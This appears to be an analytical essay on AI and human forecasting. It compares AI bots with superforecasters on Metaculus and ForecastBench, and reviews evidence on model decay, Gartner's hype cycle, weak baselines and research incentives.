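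The gap between the system and the crowd was tiny. Giving 90% to the wrong answer on a single question adds about 0.0046 to an average score over 177 questions, more than twice that gap. In September 2024 the researcher Danny Halawi tested the system on different questions and reported informally that the result did not replicate.

Some backtests instead tell a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. This doesn't work, because an instruction cannot remove what the model learned in training. Suppose a model has read about the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 and must forecast, as if it were January, whether a large American bank will fail that year. Even if it doesn't mention the collapse, it may find a failure more plausible than a forecaster in January would have. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which Metaculus cites, measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when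 models had to pretend not to know.

In a more careful backtest, a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers found leaked information in only 1.65% of search results. They also tested the system live against market prices, but 64 questions were too few to show which was more accurate.

### The live record on Metaculus

Metaculus has compared bots with people on live questions since 2024. A team of ten professionals, whom it picked for their forecasting records, and a team of the ten best bots forecast the same questions, and the organisers hide the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. On yes-or-no questions, the bots' score is

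100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

Suppose the bots give an event a 70% chance and the professionals give it 80%. If it happens, the bots score −13. If it doesn't, they score +41, because they gave the true outcome a 30% chance and the professionals gave it 20%. Extreme forecasts are risky under this rule. Forecasting 99% instead of 95% gains 4 points if the event happens and loses 161 if it doesn't, which may be why many successful bots cap their forecasts.

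The table combines results from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
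| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

A score of −20 is like giving a 57% chance to something that happened when the professionals gave it 70%. A score of −1.25 is like giving it 69%. The first four results show no improvement, and the small change between the last two could easily be chance, so nearly all the measured progress came between mid-2025 and early 2026, in a jump far larger than the noise. In spring, Metaculus chose the ten bots by their scores on other questions, so luck in picking the team did not inflate the team's result.

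Averaging forecasts helps only when the forecasters are good. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer, far below the top ten. In spring, Metaculus found that the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse.

Individual professionals still have an advantage. In spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot, and in summer four did. Combining forecasts has probably helped bots more than professionals, since in spring the bot team was much closer to the professionals than its best member was.

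The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions open to people and machines, allows a looser comparison between the two. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's bot came third. Forecasters on the site then put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. In September an AI system won the Cup for the first time, and another came second, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

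Fifty questions leave a lot to luck, and with so many bots entering, the winner's score tends to overstate its skill. Another of Preseen's bots was in the top ten in spring but had dropped to about 40th partway through the summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, compares the Cups to exhibition matches. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, mainly because a system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

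### ForecastBench and its old human scores

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a larger live test called ForecastBench. Every two weeks it asks 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come automatically from data series, such as whether expected inflation will rise by a given date, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model 0.101 on a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Extending the trend, they expected the models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

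In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system came closest, with a p-value of 0.41 in a test of the hypothesis that the two were equally accurate. It was also the first system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. By October, according to Harford, superforecasters scored 68.9 on the institute's index, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect forecasts score 100 and always saying 50% scores 50.

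The institute warned that the uncertainty ranges overlapped substantially and were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Its superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions that the AI systems answered. This estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, and in mid-October it was still gathering human forecasts.

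Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects more strongly. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their answers, although experiments have found that teams outperform individuals. The company also considers many of the market questions too easy to answer from data, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster warns that with so many systems being tested, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

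The complaint about the old baseline is fair, especially since human forecasters can now use language models. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the same weakness. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because both teams answer the same questions in the same weeks. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's earlier statement that its professionals led by a large margin, but the 2026 results have made that statement out of date. Metaculus questions mostly resolve within months, so they provide little evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

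### Beating the price in the prompt

ForecastBench gives competing systems the current price for each market question, and some models repeat it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, and Bastani and colleagues found that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying the price is a sensible way to get a good score, but it shows little forecasting ability.

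In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how many systems add information to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correction for the 527 tests. Copying the market can be hard to beat because every mistaken departure from a good price reduces accuracy. If the true chance is 36%, a forecast of 46% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01.

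The comparison is a little harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while the price in the prompt was ten days older and less accurate. Beating the older price is an easier test. Dominus calculated that copying it would score 70.9 on the index for market questions, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better.

ForecastBench's own plain models, which cannot search the web, scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Most of their apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the market.

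Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest to showing a real advantage over the market. Each had a p-value below 0.02 when tested alone. Dominus argues that these single tests are fair because other people had already singled out both forecasters. This argument is weaker for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its high score on much the same questions. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions, against 0.100 for the market. They had also seen the older prices.

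People also beat a prediction market in the November 2026 US Senate elections. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives average Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races, assuming the Democrat won Alaska, where votes were still being counted. The superforecasters led either way. But the company did its own scoring, and the races were not independent. The superforecasters gave several Democrats better odds than the market did, so a good year for the party would have improved their scores in many states at once.

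The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, using a backtest that began in November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the system matched the market but did not beat it, and its written explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Such a system is least useful for questions that have no market, which include most of those a company or ministry would pay to have answered.

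### Ageing models and stronger rivals

A language model's knowledge stops at the end of its training data, so a system that keeps using one model should slowly get worse. The Daily Oracle benchmark measured this with a four-year backtest. Metaculus reports that performance fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions as the training data aged. Giving the models recent articles reduced the decline but did not remove it. Some of the decline may reflect leakage, since a model can remember answers to older questions.

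Metaculus's template bots fell in the rankings because other developers improved faster, not because the bots decayed. They came 4th, 6th, 1st, 2nd and 10th in five tournaments between 2024 and autumn 2025, but in spring 2026, for the first time, none reached the top ten. The best of them were probably more accurate than before, since their prompt had barely changed and Metaculus kept adding newer models.

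A template bot using OpenAI's o3 model finished second among all bots in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 it was still fourth among 65 template bots, ahead of bots using several newer models, but it was no longer in the overall top 20. Its news search probably kept it from becoming outdated, but bots with better software overtook it.

Start-ups face the same pressure from the companies that make the underlying models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimated in November that models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. A forecasting company may therefore have to rebuild its advantage about twice a year.

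Scores can also fall without forecasters getting worse. On ForecastBench's market questions, the superforecasters' index dropped from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024. Dominus traced the drop to the index's scaling, which depends on the difficulty of the whole question pool, so old scores fell when the pool became harder. Anyone who looked only at the leaderboard could have mistaken this for a decline in forecasting skill.

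### Where the wave stands

Attention to language models as forecasters has surged, although the known investment in forecasting start-ups is small. There are also many candidate models. Metaculus had 173 bots in spring 2026 and 274 in summer, and ForecastBench had tested 527 entries by August.

On the third step, the evidence suggests that AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Early claims that AI had beaten them were wrong, but AI and human teams are now level in a fair live test on Metaculus, and the best systems clearly outscore ordinary people on ForecastBench. No system has convincingly beaten market prices in public tests. AI systems are also less proven on some kinds of question. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute found that they did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash.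 In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and it did.

The fourth step barely applies so far. Individual winners change quickly, but stronger systems replace them, and the best bots as a group have not lost ground. Future results will also test a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because the outcomes depend heavily on chance and people are already near the limit of accuracy. The Metaculus result is consistent with such a limit, but a system that is still improving would also reach parity with people before overtaking them.

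## Systematic evidence on hype cycles, model decay and incentives

A history of forecasting told through its best-known waves risks overrepresenting the ones that ended badly. Counting outcomes across many technologies or models reduces that risk if the people counting choose cases fairly and define failure. Several researchers and journalists have made such counts for hype cycles, ageing models and published claims of progress.

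### Gartner's curve and Gartner's charts

Since 1995 Gartner has published charts that place dozens of emerging technologies on its curve, and tests of the curve mostly use these charts as data. Gartner decides where each technology belongs from stock-market activity, media mentions and client questions, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*. These indicators don't measure how well a technology works.

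Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies in its reports. They suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

The venture capitalist Michael Mullany found no useful retrospective of the hype cycle charts, so he wrote one, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). As Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* recounts, he reviewed all seventeen emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology does not follow the curve. Only a handful of more than 200 technologies had appeared early and then moved through the phases roughly in order. Mullany thought the curve feels true because people remember the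 technologies that succeeded and unconsciously remember old predictions as better than they were.

A 2024 column in The Economist, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, extended this work by combining Gartner's placements with the magazine's own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover.

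If the fifth of technologies that complete the cycle are the same ones as the four in ten that climb out of the trough after falling in, about half of all technologies must have fallen into it (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5). Out of ten technologies, two would complete the cycle, three would fall into the trough and stay there, and five would never enter it. Some of those five would spread without a crash, and others would fade earlier.

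The column does not explain how its journalists classified each technology, and the classification is partly a matter of opinion. Mullany counted cloud computing among the few technologies that followed the curve, while the column cites it as an example of steady growth without euphoria or a bust.

The charts also have gaps. The technology critic David Gerard notes that smartphones first appeared on them in 2006, already past the peak and on the Slope of Enlightenment. *The Fog of Technology* (Dahlen, 2025) found that 18% of charted technologies reached the adoption phase, close to the Economist's figure of a fifth. It also found that Gartner typically tracked a technology for only a year and a half. A technology that disappears from the chart may have failed, merged with another or become too ordinary to list.

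A Gartner analyst told The Irish Times that a cycle can last 10 to 30 years, so some technologies that fell in the 2010s could still recover. The estimate that six in ten never recover may therefore be too high.

Technologies can move backwards on the hype cycle. *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (THE Journal, 2024) reports that Gartner placed cloud AI services on the Slope of Enlightenment in 2023 and in the trough a year later. Gartner explained that many services based on generative AI had entered the category and were unreliable or short of capacity. The category now covered different products, so the older services had not necessarily got worse.

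A more basic difficulty is that the shape of the curve assumes recovery. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) explains that it combines a hump of expectations, which rises and falls, with an S-shaped curve of technical maturity, which only rises. The combined line therefore has to recover after the hump, and a technology that never matures would need a different curve. Gartner now has a category for such cases, "obsolete before plateau", though Gerard argues that it still plays down technologies that are almost entirely hype.

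Recent academic work has not resolved doubts about Gartner's hype curve. Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025), in *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, systematically reviewed the literature and found flaws in the curve's methods and information-gathering, but also some benefits. They want a mathematical version that researchers can test. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) notes that few studies have validated the curve with real-time data, and *Modeling Hype* describes the evidence as mixed.

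The curve is also hard to use as events unfold. The Economist's column appeared after AI shares had fallen 10% in a month, when many people thought the peak had passed. But venture investment in generative AI has kept growing into 2026, according to Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?*.

### Where the figure of 91% comes from

Claims that forecasting models decay often rest on one figure, 91%. It comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). Fiddler, which sells software for monitoring machine-learning models, applies the figure to such models in general in its headline *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*, but the study tested something much narrower.

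They used four standard kinds of model: a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, a random forest, boosted trees and a small neural network. They applied each to 32 data sets, which made 128 pairs. For each pair they simulated 20,000 launches. In each simulation they picked a random date, trained the model on the previous year's data and tested it after a random delay. They measured ageing as

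relative error = mean squared error after the delay ÷ mean squared error at launch

A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues reported that models degraded in 91% of the pairs, or about 116 of 128. They chose data without sudden jumps and pairs that predicted well at launch, so the result shows that a good model can deteriorate even without a sudden change in the data.

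However, they did not state how much worse a model had to become to count as degraded, so the 116 could include both a slow rise in error of a few per cent and a sudden collapse. The 32 data sets also cover few subjects. Fifteen recorded flight delays at American airports, 11 recorded share prices, four came from different clinics, and two were weather series from the city of Basel. A problem with forecasting share prices would therefore affect 44 of the 128 pairs.

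Random forests and ordinary boosted trees predict by combining values from their training data, so they handle a steady rise badly. If a share traded between $80 and $120 during the training year and later reaches $200, a random forest will still forecast at most $120. Its error grows because the price has left the training range, even if the market works as before. Forecasting the daily change in price would avoid much of this error.

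The study also lacked a naive benchmark, so it cannot show whether the models lost an advantage over simple forecasts. If a model's error doubles from 4 to 8 while the naive forecast's error doubles from 8 to 16, the model has degraded by this measure, but its error is still half the naive forecast's. The fourth step of the pattern is about the size of this lead, which researchers have measured much better for published stock predictors.

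Finally, nobody retrained the models during the test. Vela and colleagues measure a model's age from its last training, so the 91% describes models that their owners never update. Their results suggest that retraining could help, because newly trained models were usually accurate at first, whatever launch date the simulation used. But they warn that automatic retraining can go wrong and needs a steady supply of recent, correctly recorded outcomes.

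How well a model aged depended heavily on its type. On one data set, the penalised regression stayed accurate for years, while a neural network trained on the same data did well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply. This fits Hand's argument that simple models age better, but Vela and colleagues did not report how often this pattern occurred.

### How often to retrain

Newer studies have tested retraining directly, and their results differ because the tasks differ. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. Without retraining, its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in a year, which is worse than random guessing. Retraining every quarter brought clear jumps in accuracy.

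*On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) tested sales models that learn from many products at once, using the M5 data and another retail data set. Retraining less often did not reduce the accuracy of their central forecasts, except for one boosted-tree model. Retraining monthly often cut computing time by 75%, and training only once cut it by 90%. These models probably stayed accurate because they take recent sales as inputs, so their forecasts respond to changes in demand even when their parameters stay fixed. A forum classifier does not adjust in this way when people start asking about new subjects.

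A sensible schedule therefore depends on how quickly a model's mistakes become more expensive and on what an update costs. Suppose a shop's model causes no extra losses in its first week, $100 in its second, $200 in its third and so on, and retraining costs $1,800. The average weekly cost would be:

| Retraining schedule | Average cost per week |
|---|---|
| Every week | $1,800 |
| Every 6 weeks | $550 |
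| Once a year | about $2,585 |

If the losses grew by only $10 a week, the best interval would be about 19 weeks. Companies seldom know these figures in advance. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) notes that the problem is common in industry but few researchers have tackled it directly. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), companies commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because they have little evidence about when a cleverer rule would do better. A new model also takes time to prepare, and the old one keeps making predictions until it is ready.

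### Gains that did not add up

Hand doubted that newer classifiers were much better than older ones, even before any decay. On the ten data sets he compared, Fisher's 1936 method achieved between about 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over guessing.

Hand also gave a mathematical reason to expect this. Useful inputs tend to overlap, so the first few capture most of what the rest could add. Suppose every input has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other input. The share of the outcome's variation that d inputs can explain is

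0.25d ÷ (1 + 0.5(d − 1))

| Number of inputs | Share explained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 38% |
| 10 | 45% |
| Unlimited | 50% |

A model with one input gets halfway to the limit, and a model with ten gets most of the way. Later improvements are so small that a shift in the population or errors in the recorded outcomes can erase them. The argument is strongest for tables of overlapping facts about people, such as credit records. It applies less well to images or language, where the useful information lies in combinations of inputs.

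For *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), the computer scientists Timothy Armstrong, Alistair Moffat, William Webber and Justin Zobel gathered the scores that search engine researchers had reported at two leading conferences, from 1998 to 2008 at one and from 2004 to 2008 at the other. Research in this field is unusually easy to check because different teams test on the same public collections of documents and queries. Dozens of experiments claimed improvements, often statistically significant ones, but the scores showed little sign of rising over the decade.

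The explanation was weak baselines. Many researchers compared their method with a system that scored below the median entrant in the original contest for that collection, and only a handful of experiments beat the contest's best automatic entry. Suppose that entry scored 0.30. One team adds a new technique to a basic system and raises its score from 0.20 to 0.23, and another adds a different technique to the same system and reaches 0.24. Both improve on their baseline, but neither beats 0.30. Nobody knows whether the two techniques would help the best system, or whether they fix the same weakness.

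Armstrong and his co-authors proposed an online database of past results so that reviewers could see this at once. Ten years later Wei Yang, Jimmy Lin and two colleagues repeated the analysis for neural search models on one popular collection. Reported scores showed no upward trend, and the best was a decade old. When the team added five neural models to a strong baseline, only one improved it significantly. Soon afterwards, systems built on Google's language model BERT began to pass the old scores, so a decade of illusory progress in search is weak evidence about whether the next method will work.

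Unequal tuning has produced similar illusions among time-series models.

### Rewards for the next new method

Weak comparisons persist partly because researchers benefit from them. A researcher can publish a paper on a new method that outperforms some other method, but usually gains much less from showing that last year's method still works. Readers then see the successes without the failed attempts. Even honest researchers can contribute to this by not publishing disappointing experiments.

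Companies have similar reasons to stress success. Epic supplied the first accuracy figures for its own sepsis score, and hospitals adopted the score before Michigan's outside test appeared. Companies can also try to influence their place on the hype cycle. Spotlight's *What Is the Gartner Hype Cycle* advertises help for clients who want to appear on a chart, including evidence and case studies to move them along the curve faster. If such help works, a technology's position partly reflects its supplier's marketing.

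New names also make old ideas seem new. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* asks whether earlier software agents, programs designed to act on a user's behalf, were a forgotten wave of AI. Agents are now back with far more capable language models, so the shared name can hide real technical change.

Sociologists of expectations study how promises shape research before anyone knows whether they will come true. Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, described in 1993 how a promise can turn into a requirement. Suppose scientists persuade a ministry that neural networks will improve economic forecasts. The ministry creates a programme for neural forecasting, and universities hire people to apply to it, who must then produce neural forecasting models. A researcher who doubts the promise may still join in, because funding is available and rivals might gain an advantage by moving first.

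The theory explains well why many candidates appear at once. It doesn't imply that the promise is false, since the same process could have produced the successful learned weather models. It also allows for people to be disappointed without giving up, because supporters can blame a poor result on immature data or a bad implementation and renew the promise.

### How many models nobody tests

Medicine offers the clearest counts of what these incentives produce. In *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, Banafsheh Arshi and colleagues (2025) used a random sample of 10,660 articles to estimate that about 148,000 articles published between 1995 and 2020 developed a model to predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome, with an acceleration after 2010. Extending the estimate to cover 1950 to 2024 gave about 248,000. The first figure has a margin of error of more than 20,000 either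 way, and the second also depends on extrapolation.

Few models receive much attention after publication. Johanna Damen and colleagues (2016) found 363 models that predict heart disease or stroke in the general population. Researchers had tested only 36% of them on people whose data wasn't used to build the model. Some of the rest may be excellent, but doctors have no way to know which.

The four-step pattern therefore could not apply to most of these 363 models, because nobody ran the comparisons in which they might have won and later lost their lead.

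### Does a surge of money cause more failures?

A surge of new models can raise the number that fail without raising the share that fail. Suppose a fair test passes 80% of truly better models and 5% of the others. The table compares an ordinary period with two kinds of surge.

| Situation | Candidates | Truly better | Real wins | False wins | Share of wins that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
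| Ordinary period | 100 | 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| Surge, ideas equally good | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| Surge, ideas worse on average | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 49 | 75% |

In the second row, false wins are ten times as common, so newspapers would have ten times as many embarrassing failures to report. But the surge would also have produced ten times as many good models, so each win is as trustworthy as before. In the third row, the money attracts poorer ideas, and most wins are false. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would need failure rates for comparable models from boom years and quiet years, judged by the same test.

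The available evidence shows that waves bring more models, but nobody seems to have measured whether the money that comes with a wave makes each forecasting model more likely to fail. Figures about failed projects don't settle the question either. For example, Gartner (2026) expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their AI-agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk controls. That is a forecast, and without the cancellation rate for ordinary software projects, it can't be used to estimate the effect of hype.

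The closest evidence comes from start-ups. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) compared companies that received their first venture capital when investors were very active with those that received it in quieter times. Companies funded in active periods were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public were worth more when they listed and held more patents, which other inventors cited more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that plentiful money leads investors to back riskier and more novel ideas, not just worse ones. If forecasting research works the same way, a surge would raise both the failure rate and the value of the best successes, though start-ups can fail for many reasons unrelated to their technology.

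### What a bust leaves behind

Defenders of hype often point to the infrastructure it leaves behind. In nineteenth-century Britain, investors including Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill bought railway shares in a mania that ended in a crash, but the companies used the money to build a national network. According to The Economist's column, the market crash of 2000 brought down 135 large dotcom companies, but the fibre-optic cables that telecoms firms had laid went on to carry the modern internet.

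The column's own estimates suggest that such recoveries are less common than the examples imply. The physical assets also matter, because railway track and buried cable last for decades, whereas computer chips lose much of their value within several years as faster ones appear. Gartner (2026) estimates that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in total revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending, financing costs and a 12% return. It warns that more than $3.5 trillion of this infrastructure could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030 if spending continues at its current pace.

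A write-down is a loss for the owner, but other people may still benefit. If data centres have to sell computing time cheaply, weather agencies and university researchers could train models they could not otherwise afford. The electricity supply, buildings and network connections would also outlast the first generation of chips.

Hype can also be defended on the grounds that it encourages exploration, and forecasting offers some support for this. Neural networks did poorly on the short business series of the 1990s, but researchers kept improving them, and their descendants now forecast hurricane tracks better than physics-based models do. Nobody in 1995 could have predicted that use, so finding it required some spending on models that failed. Less of this spending is needed when failures are public, as they were on the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, because a team planning a new model can see what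 has already failed.
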